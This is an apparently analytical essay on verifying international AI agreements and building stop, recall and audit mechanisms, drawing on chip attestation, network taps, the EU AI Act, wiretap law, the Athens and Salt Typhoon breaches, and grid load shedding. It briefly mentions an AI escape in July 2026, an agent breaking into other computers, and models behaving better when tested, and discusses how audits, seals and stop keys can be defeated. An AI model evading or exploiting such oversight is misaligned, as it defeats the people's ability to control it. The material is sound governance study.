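*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats records made by chips as one of six layers of evidence, each meant to be able to expose a violation even if the others fail.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Flaws in the hardware are hard to repair |
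| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The devices and the analysis need more development |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how much computing took place | The estimate is imprecise and says little about the purpose |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Contradictions between what people say | Some people lie well |
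| Intelligence agencies | Information the owner did not choose to give | Other countries may not believe it |

Power meters can reveal computing that left no record. Suppose the meters indicate that a data centre did 100 units of computing in a month, and the declared jobs account for 70. The owner then has to explain the other 30. An honest owner might also fail this test, for instance if its software is inefficient, so Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification before investigating more closely.

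If three independent layers each missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it only 12.5 per cent of the time. But the layers may not be fully independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence can also tell them what to say in interviews.

Baker and colleagues consider chips the most revealing source and the hardest to secure. Customers pay for speed, and manufacturers often give up some security to provide it. If a flaw could not be repaired, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Staff are the easiest source to use soon, because whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. In their catalogue, Barnett and colleagues likewise gave whistleblowers and periodic inspections of data centres their highest grade for readiness. They gave automated auditors (AI systems that monitor AI development) the lowest.

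Network taps can work with chips that people already own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes fingerprints of all the traffic and sends only those to the auditor. On the cable to the auditor, a passive splitter, which is a piece of glass that divides the light, gives the owner an identical copy. The owner can therefore check that nothing else is leaving, and neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The auditor can later pick any fingerprint and require the owner to produce the original data in a secure facility, where they rerun the job.

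Nobody has yet tested the complete device. It also depends on physical inspection, because an owner could lay another cable.

### Audits inside attested hardware

To test a private model, usually either the developer has to show the auditor the model or the auditor has to show the developer the test. Attested hardware avoids both by running a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running, so a remote user can check the program before sending it any secrets.

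Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works in five steps:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. The sealed area starts and issues an attestation, which both the auditor and the developer check.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The sealed area runs the test and releases only the overall result.
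5. It signs a statement linking the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.

A user can later connect to a model in another sealed area and confirm that its fingerprint matches the one in the log. This prevents a developer from having a cautious model tested and then selling a different one. A match doesn't show that the test was any good, or that the model behaves as well when it isn't being tested.

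The prototype was slow because its sealed area had no AI chip. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while an ordinary AI chip running a less compressed version of the same small model produced 202. In April 2026, Ansari still considered the sealed areas on AI chips better suited to small checks on one chip than to large training runs.

That limit has since changed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the speed of a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with and without the protection. With it, running a model was about 1 to 3 per cent slower if they configured the software well, and 30 to 40 per cent slower if they didn't. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing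 company. They did not test whether the protection keeps attackers out, and they used a single machine, while the largest training runs use thousands.

Attested inference nearly counts as idle, because the slowdown is only 1 to 3 per cent. Microsoft already offers it commercially and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model and its instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A slowdown of 10 per cent or more in training is a real restriction, because a 100-day run would take at least 110 days.

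In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on ordinary chips and use the sealed area only for the audit. Their system divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few steps, and records fingerprints at the edges of every block. The auditor later reruns a random selection of blocks inside the sealed area. If a company falsifies 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random exposes the fraud about 65 per cent of the time. Recording the fingerprints added between 11 and 36 per cent to the training time of two language models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The overhead was lower for the larger model, so it may fall further with scale, but at these sizes the method saves little time compared with training inside the sealed area on Nvidia's newest chips. Its main advantage is that the training chips don't need a sealed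 area.

All these methods depend on hardware that attackers have broken before. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke one of Intel's certified security chips with a laptop, and 55 flaws found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD. Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers would reduce the chance of a false result but increase the chance of a leak, since an attacker could steal the model by breaking into any one of the machines.

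### When evidence afterwards is enough

A tamper-resistant design has to withstand every attack for as long as the equipment is in use, while a tamper-evident one only has to show inspectors that somebody attacked it. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks damage the chip, so he would put it in packaging that shows signs of tampering and rely on inspections.

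The packaging could be a numbered seal across the server's case, or an enclosure that breaks visibly when somebody opens it. In independent tests, people have often opened and replaced seals without leaving obvious traces, so a government should not rely on a seal alone. Baker and colleagues propose combining tamper-evident enclosures with cameras and routine inspections of a random sample of the enclosures. The data centre's owner could also take apart some of the monitoring devices to check that they contain no hidden spying functions.

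Evidence collected afterwards is enough if the violation takes longer than the gap between inspections. Inspectors who come every month can discover a forbidden three-month training run before it finishes, but they would come too late to stop an escape like the one in July 2026.

It can also be enough if the offender has something to lose. In a simple model, cheating doesn't pay when:

*d* × *P* > *G*

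Here *d* is the chance of discovery, *P* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating. If a company would gain $1 billion and auditors would catch it 95 per cent of the time, a penalty of about $1.05 billion would deter it. No fine would deter a government that expected a secret training run to give it permanent military superiority. Shavit's scheme assumes an owner who cheats only if it can still appear to comply. Against anyone else, evidence is useful only if it arrives early enough for others to act on it. Preventing the forbidden work requires a physical barrier or one of the secure processors that enforce rules.

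Tamper evidence can also come first, with tamper resistance added later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips. Meanwhile, countries would develop tamper-resistant checks inside the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and let owners use their chips for more purposes.

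### What it costs to keep the records

A snapshot of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, but its fingerprint takes up only 32 bytes. A developer that saves 1,000 snapshots during a training run needs 2,000 terabytes for the snapshots and 32 kilobytes for the fingerprints.

A fingerprint is useful only if the snapshot still exists. An auditor can use it to confirm that a file is the original, but nobody can recreate the file from it. If a developer deleted its snapshots, neither the developer nor the auditor could prove anything from the fingerprints. Rules on record-keeping therefore have to cover the snapshots as well as the fingerprints.

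The snapshots are fairly cheap to keep. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte hard drive at €500, so storing 2,000 terabytes would take 72 drives and cost €36,000. Backup copies and the extra data needed to restart training might multiply this several times, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training such a model.

Cankaya and colleagues also estimate the cost of storing everything that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips sends to its customers in a year. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, this comes to 1.26 million terabytes and €22.5 million in hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Ordinary compression and less repetitive formatting could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude. Baker and colleagues, who assume that a company keeps its users' data for a month, estimate that storage costs roughly 0.01 per cent as much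 as running the model. The two estimates measure different things, but both suggest that cost is a weak reason not to keep records.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Privacy is a stronger reason. A company's record of every conversation is a target for theft, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to store less. Large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request, and small customers could be exempt. A company could also delete most data within days if nobody has found a discrepancy, although this would prevent an audit of a problem discovered months later.

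Their most promising idea is for the company to send the inspector fingerprints of all its records. The inspector chooses some of the records at random without knowing what they contain, and the company keeps only those. A company that kept one in a thousand of its billion conversations would still have a million, far more than the 299 needed to detect false records if 1 per cent were false. That is enough to check the company's general honesty, but the other 999 million conversations would be gone, so investigators looking into a particular crime would probably find nothing.

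A fingerprint can reveal the text it covers if that text is short. A language model typically chooses each token from about 200,000 possibilities. If every fingerprint covered a single token, an auditor could compute all 200,000 fingerprints in advance and look up which token each one covers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an auditor with one specialised chip could guess sensible text of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend that each fingerprint cover at least ten tokens.

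Developers worry more about their weights and training methods, which a foreign inspector could pass to a competitor. Shavit would address this with the shared group of computers, which would have no outside connection. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines, while the developer controls what leaves the building. Jin and colleagues keep the weights inside the sealed area and let only the verdict out. These arrangements greatly reduce the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it, and a developer with a uniquely valuable model could reasonably refuse to be the first to try them.

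People may also want to know when an auditor has seen their data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that must declare and sign each disclosure before passing a user's data to the provider. In a test, the provider received an investigation report whose text exactly matched the declaration the user could see. A system like this would let users check what an audit had disclosed about them.

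### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some record-keeping compulsory, but these duties have not yet started. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

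These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as for hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

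Article 12 does not require fingerprints or a copy held by an outsider, so a supplier could comply with a log it can edit unnoticed. It also concerns systems in use and doesn't require developers to keep snapshots from training. A supplier could make its log tamper-evident at almost no cost by regularly sending the root of a Merkle tree to a regulator. The postponement is harder to make up for. If a hiring system keeps no logs until December 2027, an applicant who suspects discrimination before then may find nothing to examine.

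## The telecom precedent: wiretap capability built into networks

Since the 1990s, American telephone companies have had to build an intervention option, called lawful intercept, into their networks. A carrier must be able to wiretap any customer, but may do so only under a court order or other legal authority. Police never listen to the great majority of customers, whose calls go through just as they would on a network without this capability. Lawful intercept is therefore close to a latent option. With about thirty years of history, it is also one of the few places to check whether a built-in option works when needed and whether the wrong people end up using it.

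### What the 1994 Act requires

Police once tapped a telephone by connecting equipment to the customer's line. Digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones made this harder, and in 1994 the U.S. Congress, in the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, gave carriers four years to adapt. Under the Act, usually known as CALEA, carriers must be able to do four things:

1. Isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, without picking up anybody else's.
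2. Give the government call-identifying information, such as the numbers at either end of a call.
3. Deliver both to the government at a location away from the carrier's premises.
4. Do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other customers and the secrecy of the tap.

A wiretap inside a carrier's switching premises requires both legal authority and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's employees, so a police officer with a court order must still ask the carrier to activate it. The U.S. Code requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, to make carriers supervise these employees and keep secure, accurate records of interceptions.

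Congress also barred law enforcement agencies from requiring carriers to use a particular design or forbidding them to add a new feature. Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows a published standard counts as complying. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the FCC to set a different one.

This kept the police out of equipment design, but it was slow. The industry published its first standard in December 1997. The FBI complained that it left out functions the police needed, and privacy groups complained that it went too far. The FCC moved the main deadline from October 1998 to June 2000.

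Encryption is the largest gap in the Act, and Congress left it on purpose. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. A carrier may therefore sell encryption that it cannot break.

The Act also required the Attorney General to publish how many interceptions carriers should be able to run at once, and how far they should be able to expand that capacity. Switches for halting AI jobs would need a similar figure, because a system that can halt one job may not be able to halt 10,000 at the same time.

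The U.S. Congress authorised $500 million over four fiscal years, chiefly to pay for retrofitting equipment in place by 1 January 1995. If the government didn't pay, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for the capability in newer equipment themselves. A similar bargain for AI would exempt existing chips and require intervention switches in new ones. AI computing capacity grows so quickly that the exemption would matter less than it did for telephone switches, which can run for decades.

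The 1994 Act exempted "information services", which include electronic messaging. But it let the FCC treat a company as a telephone carrier if its service replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service and covering it was in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this provision, without a vote in Congress, to extend the Act to broadband companies that run their own lines and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

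Without that provision, the Act would have lost much of its use as calls moved to the internet. Critics call such extensions function creep, and the companies and voters who accepted wiretaps on telephone lines in 1994 could hardly have known that the Act would later cover broadband. A similarly flexible AI law would also stay useful for longer, but people asked to support it would have to guess what it will cover in ten years.

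### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, a year and a half before CALEA, the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA) while keeping them accessible to police. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies each kept half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and combine them to decrypt the conversation, but until then the phone worked like any other encrypted phone.

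Few people wanted a phone with the Clipper chip. Adoption was voluntary, and other encryption products did not give the government a key. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. The NSA kept the cipher secret, so most outside experts could not check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while making the government's access useless. The government became the main customer, and within a few years it had moved on to other proposals.

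As far as anyone knows, nobody ever stole the Clipper keys. The project failed mainly because the spare key didn't benefit customers, and they could buy other products. Nvidia has cited Clipper in arguing against kill switches in its chips, but buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption had in 1994. CALEA survived because every carrier had to comply, so customers could not switch to one without wiretap capability. Clipper is therefore a better warning about kill switches that are voluntary, or that one country requires while rival manufacturers abroad leave them out.

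### Athens, 2004 and 2005

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, upgraded the software in its switches, the computers that connect calls. The new version, from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, included functions for tapping calls. Ericsson sold a separate program for entering and managing wiretap requests, but Vodafone had not bought it. The switches could therefore tap calls, although the carrier had no system for doing so lawfully.

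In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders began using the tapping functions. *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article by Prevelakis and Spinellis based largely on testimony to the Greek parliament, reports that the intruders tapped about a hundred phones for almost seven months. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military staff, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. The intruders could listen to the calls and also received location information. Nobody has found any recordings, so the number of conversations they heard is unknown.

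Vodafone discovered the taps by chance. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally disrupted the delivery of text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and more than five weeks later Ericsson reported that somebody had installed unauthorised software.

The program that Vodafone hadn't bought might have exposed the intruders sooner. It lists the wiretaps that staff have requested, while the switch keeps an official list of running taps. A tap that appears only on the switch's list is probably illegal. But the intruders kept their taps off both lists, so comparing the lists might not have exposed them.

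Vodafone then lost most of the evidence. It removed the software at once, which almost certainly warned the intruders. The switches kept command records for only five days because billing data needed the same disk space. In July 2005 an upgrade erased the access logs on two servers, and Vodafone later destroyed the visitors' book for the relevant period under its usual six-month rule. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

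A Greek decree on how lawful interception should work took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the software's removal. The tapping functions had by then been in the network for about two years. Because they restricted no one and weren't supposed to be used, no one at Vodafone was assigned to monitor them. Proposals to put switches in chips now and decide later who has authority over them would create the same situation on a larger scale. If the staff, records and rules aren't ready, it would be safer to ship the chips without the function, or with a version that someone must activate in person at the machine.

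According to Spinellis's summary in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Blaze and Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, both saw the case as evidence that built-in interception functions attract abuse. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure, which Spinellis found severely lacking at Vodafone. One case can't show how often such functions attract intruders, but it does show that intruders can use a function that its owner is not using.

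### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the press revealed that Chinese state-backed hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American carriers. The FCC puts the number at at least eight in the United States, while Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) gives about 80 providers worldwide. The hackers used known security flaws, which the carriers could have fixed.

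Early reports described wiretap systems as the hackers' focus. Officials later told reporters that this was wrong and that the systems were "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, named three kinds of information that the hackers had taken or compromised:

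- records of customers' calls
- private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics
- some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders

A senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had entered the wiretap systems, but said they had not necessarily used those systems to get into the networks. Nextgov/FCW reported that investigators at two of the companies found the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system.

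Salt Typhoon is therefore weaker evidence against built-in access than people often assume. The hackers would probably have broken into these carriers and taken call records even if CALEA had never existed. But a carrier's wiretap system also holds information that a foreign intelligence service would especially want, such as which of its own agents the FBI is watching. It is unclear from the joint statement whether the hackers obtained any information like this.

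Many of the breached systems lacked adequate logging, as in Athens, and in December 2024 officials still could not say whether the hackers had gone. The government had been slow to act on the problem. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government was warned in 2022 that weaknesses in the networks had created a "perilous" situation.

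The government's own wiretap systems are also vulnerable. In February 2026 the FBI discovered abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. It later classed the breach as a major incident, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The network held surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. An authority that can order an AI system to stop would need to protect its own computers as well as the shutdown mechanism.

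Encryption, which Congress had left alone in 1994, limited the damage from Salt Typhoon. According to the privacy group EPIC, the FBI afterward recommended that Americans replace ordinary text messages with end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. The FBI had spent much of the previous decade asking technology companies for a way to read such messages.

### The duty to guard the tap

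CALEA clearly requires carriers to build wiretap capability, but whether it requires them to protect that capability is open to dispute. In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that the section on authorised interceptions also obliges carriers to secure their networks against unauthorised access. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

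In November 2025 the FCC, under new leadership, rescinded the ruling by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that the section covers only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises". It also argued that "interception" means capturing communications in transit, whereas the precautions would also protect stored data. It thought the FCC should have consulted the public and adopted formal rules, and it preferred the voluntary improvements carriers had agreed to make, including fixing known flaws faster.

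Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that "handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers." She had proposed a new process with public comment, which would have answered the complaint about procedure, but the majority declined. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* that senators from both parties introduced a bill in September 2026 to create voluntary security standards with independent certification.

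The majority's reading fits the words of the Act, but it means the section does not cover the other parts of the network, from which the hackers reached the wiretap systems. CALEA thus requires carriers to have a tap but not to secure the network around it. Legislators who require AI companies to build a switch could avoid this gap by also requiring them, in the same law, to secure every system from which somebody could reach the switch.

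### Access for one party only

In July 2015, while American and British officials were asking for guaranteed access to encrypted data, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze and Bellovin, published *Keys Under Doormats*. The report argued that nobody knew how to provide this access without also helping criminals and foreign governments. Software can't check whether a judge approved a request, only whether the person making it has the right key.

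The report gives three technical reasons. First, well-designed systems discard the key to a conversation when it ends, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed access requires somebody to keep a way of reading them. Second, access features make software more complicated, which leads to more flaws, and these features are harder to test because police would use them in secret. Third, whoever holds the keys becomes an attractive target. The report mentions the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, from which hackers had recently stolen the records of millions of government employees.

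The fifteen also warned that if American police can read messages on a phone sold worldwide, the Chinese government will expect the same access.

Law enforcement officials had two main replies. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in 2014 that he wanted a front door with clear legal rules, not a back door. He later suggested that the experts had not tried hard enough to find a solution. These replies do little to answer the experts, since legal rules don't stop intruders, and the report had asked officials for a specific design to examine.

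William Barr, then Attorney General, gave a better reply in 2019. He argued that no system is perfectly secure, so lawful access should be judged by how much risk it would add. He asked, for example, whether raising protection from 99 to 99.5 per cent would justify a large loss of public safety. He also pointed out that technology companies already guard the extremely powerful keys they use to sign software updates, and said he knew of no case in which a stolen update key had defeated encryption.

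Barr's comparison with update keys is less convincing for wiretaps than for AI switches. A company signs updates on its own schedule, under procedures it controls, and can keep the key offline between updates. American courts have authorised roughly 2,000 to 4,000 criminal wiretaps a year over the past decade, so many people in many places need to be able to use wiretap access. A stop key for AI would be more like an update key, because its holders would rarely use it outside drills.

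However, guarding the key may not be enough. In 2020 intruders placed malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. SolarWinds signed the update itself, so the intruders did not need to steal the signing key. Someone who could insert a false order into the normal approval process could stop AI systems in the same way.

Spreading access among many holders makes an intrusion more likely but less severe. Suppose that 80 equally large carriers can each tap only their own customers, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of an intrusion in a given year. The chance of at least one intrusion is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55 per cent. If a single agency holds a key to all 80 networks and faces the same risk as one carrier, the chance is 1 per cent, but the intruder can reach every customer. On average, 1 per cent of customers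 are exposed each year in both cases.

A worldwide stop key needs much better protection than a single company's own. If an intruder stops one AI company, its customers may be able to switch to another, but they have nowhere to go if an intruder stops every company. Dividing the key between two agencies helps, as Clipper's designers intended. If each half has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets both is one in 10,000. That chance would be higher if both agencies used the same flawed software.

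### Wiretaps compared with pause, recall and audit

A wiretap collects the content of conversations and works only if the target doesn't notice it, whereas a pause collects no content and is obvious to the people it affects. Recall is mostly like a pause, while an audit is more like a wiretap.

| Option | Who notices its use | What an intruder gains | Can the victim undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
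| Wiretap | Nobody outside the carrier and the police | Conversations and call records | No |
| Pause | The owner, usually within minutes | Disruption, or the power to threaten it | Mostly, by restarting |
| Recall | Users, unless the replacement behaves much like the original | Disruption, or a return to a version with known flaws | Yes, if the developer kept the weights |
| Audit | Perhaps nobody, if the intruder only copies data | Customers' prompts, weights or training methods | No |

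These differences weaken the telecom argument against a pause. The Athens intruders could listen for seven months because their victims' phones worked normally. An unauthorised stop order would interrupt somebody's work, and the owner would start looking for the cause the same day. Outsiders can also test the pause mechanism, watch drills and read a public record of every order, because a pause, unlike a wiretap, doesn't have to be hidden from its targets.

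A pause being visible doesn't protect anybody until the first use, though, because somebody who steals a stop key can keep it for years without revealing the theft. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote in 2025 that foreign adversaries attack American networks for espionage and potential sabotage. For a saboteur, halting a rival's data centres on the first day of a war could be worth more than years of eavesdropping. A partial pause is also easier to hide than a full one, because an owner might blame a 5 per cent slowdown on ordinary faults.

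A pause mechanism exposes no content only if all it can do is stop and restart the work. If firmware updates can change a chip's rules, an intruder who controlled the updates might be able to make the chip copy data. The objections in *Keys Under Doormats* would then apply almost in full. A simple stop circuit is less flexible, but an intruder could steal much less through it.

CALEA's requirement that an employee act before a tap begins would work well in a data centre, where the operator's staff could carry out a government's stop order. But it would work poorly for stopping an agent that is breaking into other companies' computers, because the attack could be over before an employee acts. An automatic pause is easier to justify than an automatic wiretap because people can restart a job that was paused by mistake, but they can't undo listening to a private conversation.

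The nearest parallel to recall is the treatment of encryption. Carriers do not have to decrypt messages when they lack the key, and developers cannot withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded. The Clipper chip was an attempt to let the government read encrypted messages by giving it a spare key in advance, but there is no equivalent for a downloaded model.

An audit carries nearly all the risks of a wiretap if the auditor holds copies of prompts or model weights. The breach of the FBI's network shows that such a collection can be compromised. If the auditor holds only fingerprints of the records and the company keeps the records themselves, an intruder can take far less from the auditor. The company's archive remains a target, but weights and training data would usually be targets even without an audit.

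## The utility precedent: load shedding, remote disconnection and plants built for later retrofit

Electricity companies sometimes deliberately cut off customers, which makes them a closer precedent for pausing AI than telephone companies are. Some of their switches act automatically when the grid is failing, and others need a command. Governments have also required power plants to leave room for equipment that nobody had yet decided to install.

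### How load shedding works

At every moment, generators have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. In Great Britain, large generators spin at a speed that makes the current alternate 50 times a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the grid can collapse.

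Load shedding stops the fall in frequency by reducing demand. Relays (automatic switches) on the local networks measure the frequency, and each disconnects a block of customers when the frequency falls to a set level. The thresholds for England and Wales are in *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by E3C, a committee of government, the regulator and industry.

| Frequency | Demand disconnected at this stage | Running total |
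|---|---|---|
| 48.80 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 48.75 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 48.70 Hz | 10% | 20% |
| 48.60 Hz | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 48.50 Hz | 7.5% | 35% |
| 48.40 Hz | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 48.20 Hz | 7.5% | 50% |
| 48.00 Hz | 5% | 55% |
| 47.80 Hz | 5% | 60% |

A later stage acts only if the earlier ones have failed to stop the fall in frequency, so a small shortage cuts off few people. Until April 2007, the last stage triggered at 47.0 Hz. A technical panel had it raised because the later stages might have acted too slowly in an extreme event.

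Load shedding easily meets the conditions for a latent option. The relays exist, the rules for them are public, and they restrict nobody while the frequency is normal. They are also rarely needed. According to E3C, in the 25 years before the August 2019 failure, generators had failed together on that scale only once, in May 2008.

A relay also avoids the main weakness of a stop command, which is that somebody has to deliver it. The relay takes its own measurement, so there is no message to block or key to steal. This works because a single number, nearly the same everywhere on the grid, shows how serious the shortage is. Nobody has a comparable number for the danger an AI system poses. A fully automatic trigger is therefore practical only for simple facts, such as a research model reaching the internet, which already triggers a pause at OpenAI.

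### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire. Protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, but the disturbance caused the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm to cut its output by 737 megawatts (MW) and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant to stop, removing another 244 MW. Small generators supplying hundreds of megawatts also disconnected. The grid soon lost about 1,500 MW in total, but its operator held only enough reserves to cover 1,000 MW.

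The reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, and the frequency began to recover. About a minute after the lightning strike, a second turbine at Little Barford shut down and more small generators dropped out. The frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, and the first stage of load shedding disconnected 892 MW of demand and 1.15 million customers, according to energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within a fifth of a second. It reached 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

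The relays saved the grid, but they were less effective than they appeared. The blocks they disconnected contained small generators as well as customers, so the relays probably removed supply along with demand. Load on the national transmission system fell by only 350 MW, about 39 per cent of the 892 MW. Some of the generators they cut off had been providing emergency reserves. Officials who cut the power to a data centre to stop an agent could make a similar mistake if the building also housed the system monitoring the agent.

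Other automatic switches, each meant to protect a single generator, had helped to cause the shortage. Many older small generators disconnect themselves if the frequency changes quickly, and this setting needlessly removed an estimated 350 to 430 MW. Ofgem also suspected that some generators had manufacturer settings that neither their owners nor the network companies knew about. AI chips that all stopped when the same licence server failed would create the same kind of problem, which would be harder to foresee if buyers did not know about the mechanism.

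Load shedding also cut off two hospitals, Newcastle Airport, a railway line on Merseyside and some water pumping stations. The relays that cut them off worked as designed. No rule required the network companies to spare such places, and a relay disconnects an area, so it usually cannot leave out one building. The companies' one error in whom they cut off was in Scotland, where a wrongly set relay disconnected 22 MW of demand at 48.8 Hz instead of 48.5 Hz.

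Both hospitals switched to backup generators. But at one water company, backup power for the pumps didn't start automatically, and about 3,000 customers had low water pressure.

Most of the disruption came from equipment that load shedding had not disconnected. On the railways around London, 29 trains shut down automatically when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart some of them, but 22 needed a technician, and operators cancelled 371 services that day. An oil refinery also shut down automatically and took several weeks to return to full operation. A short AI pause could likewise cause long interruptions, so it would be useful to find out in advance which customers' systems can restart without help.

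Restarting also needs rules. Two network companies reconnected customers before the grid operator had told them to, which could have brought the frequency down again. They later agreed to pay a combined £1.5 million. The operator issued its first public statement at 18:27, more than an hour and a half after the lightning strike, when everyone already had power again. During an AI pause, customers who heard nothing for that long might mistake the pause for an ordinary fault and move their work to another provider.

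### Off switches in smart meters

A smart meter with a remote switch can cut off one home without affecting the rest of the street. In 2010 the security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned about a plan to replace Britain's 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters that energy companies could turn off remotely. According to their blog post *Who controls the off switch?* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2010), energy companies wanted to move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment without getting court orders. The switches could also carry out rolling power cuts during a shortage, according to the abstract of their paper, reproduced in Schneier's *Security Vulnerabilities of Smart Electricity Meters* (2010).

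The court order had been a nuisance for the companies, but it had also protected their customers. A remote switch can remove such protection by making an existing power easier to use. If chip makers could stop a chip remotely for safety reasons, they could also stop it over an unpaid bill, unless the law or the contract forbade it.

Anderson and Fuloria's main worry was that an enemy who gained control of the switches could turn off the lights across a whole country. They discussed four safeguards:

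- *Shared control*: more than one party has to approve a command, as with nuclear weapons.
- *Backup keys*: the meters can change to a second key if somebody steals the first.
- *Rate limits*: the system disconnects only a certain number of meters in a given time.
- *Local override*: somebody at the meter can turn the power back on.

Rate limits are very effective for meters. If the system allowed 10,000 disconnections a day, energy companies could still turn off 3.65 million meters a year, far more than they would ever need to. An attacker with a stolen key would need almost 13 years to reach all 47 million meters. The limit hardly interferes with the companies' work because they have no legitimate reason to disconnect everybody at once.

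A rate limit on AI off switches could block their most important use, because a government trying to stop a dangerous model might need to shut down many sites at once. One solution is to let a single authority stop a few sites quickly but require several authorities to approve a larger stop.

Whether to include a local override depends on whom the switch is meant to protect against. An override would let a data centre recover from a false order within minutes, which makes a stolen key much less useful, but it would also let an unwilling owner cancel a genuine order. A company that wants protection from its own agents could safely have an override that only staff in the building can operate.

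### Texas Senate Bill 6

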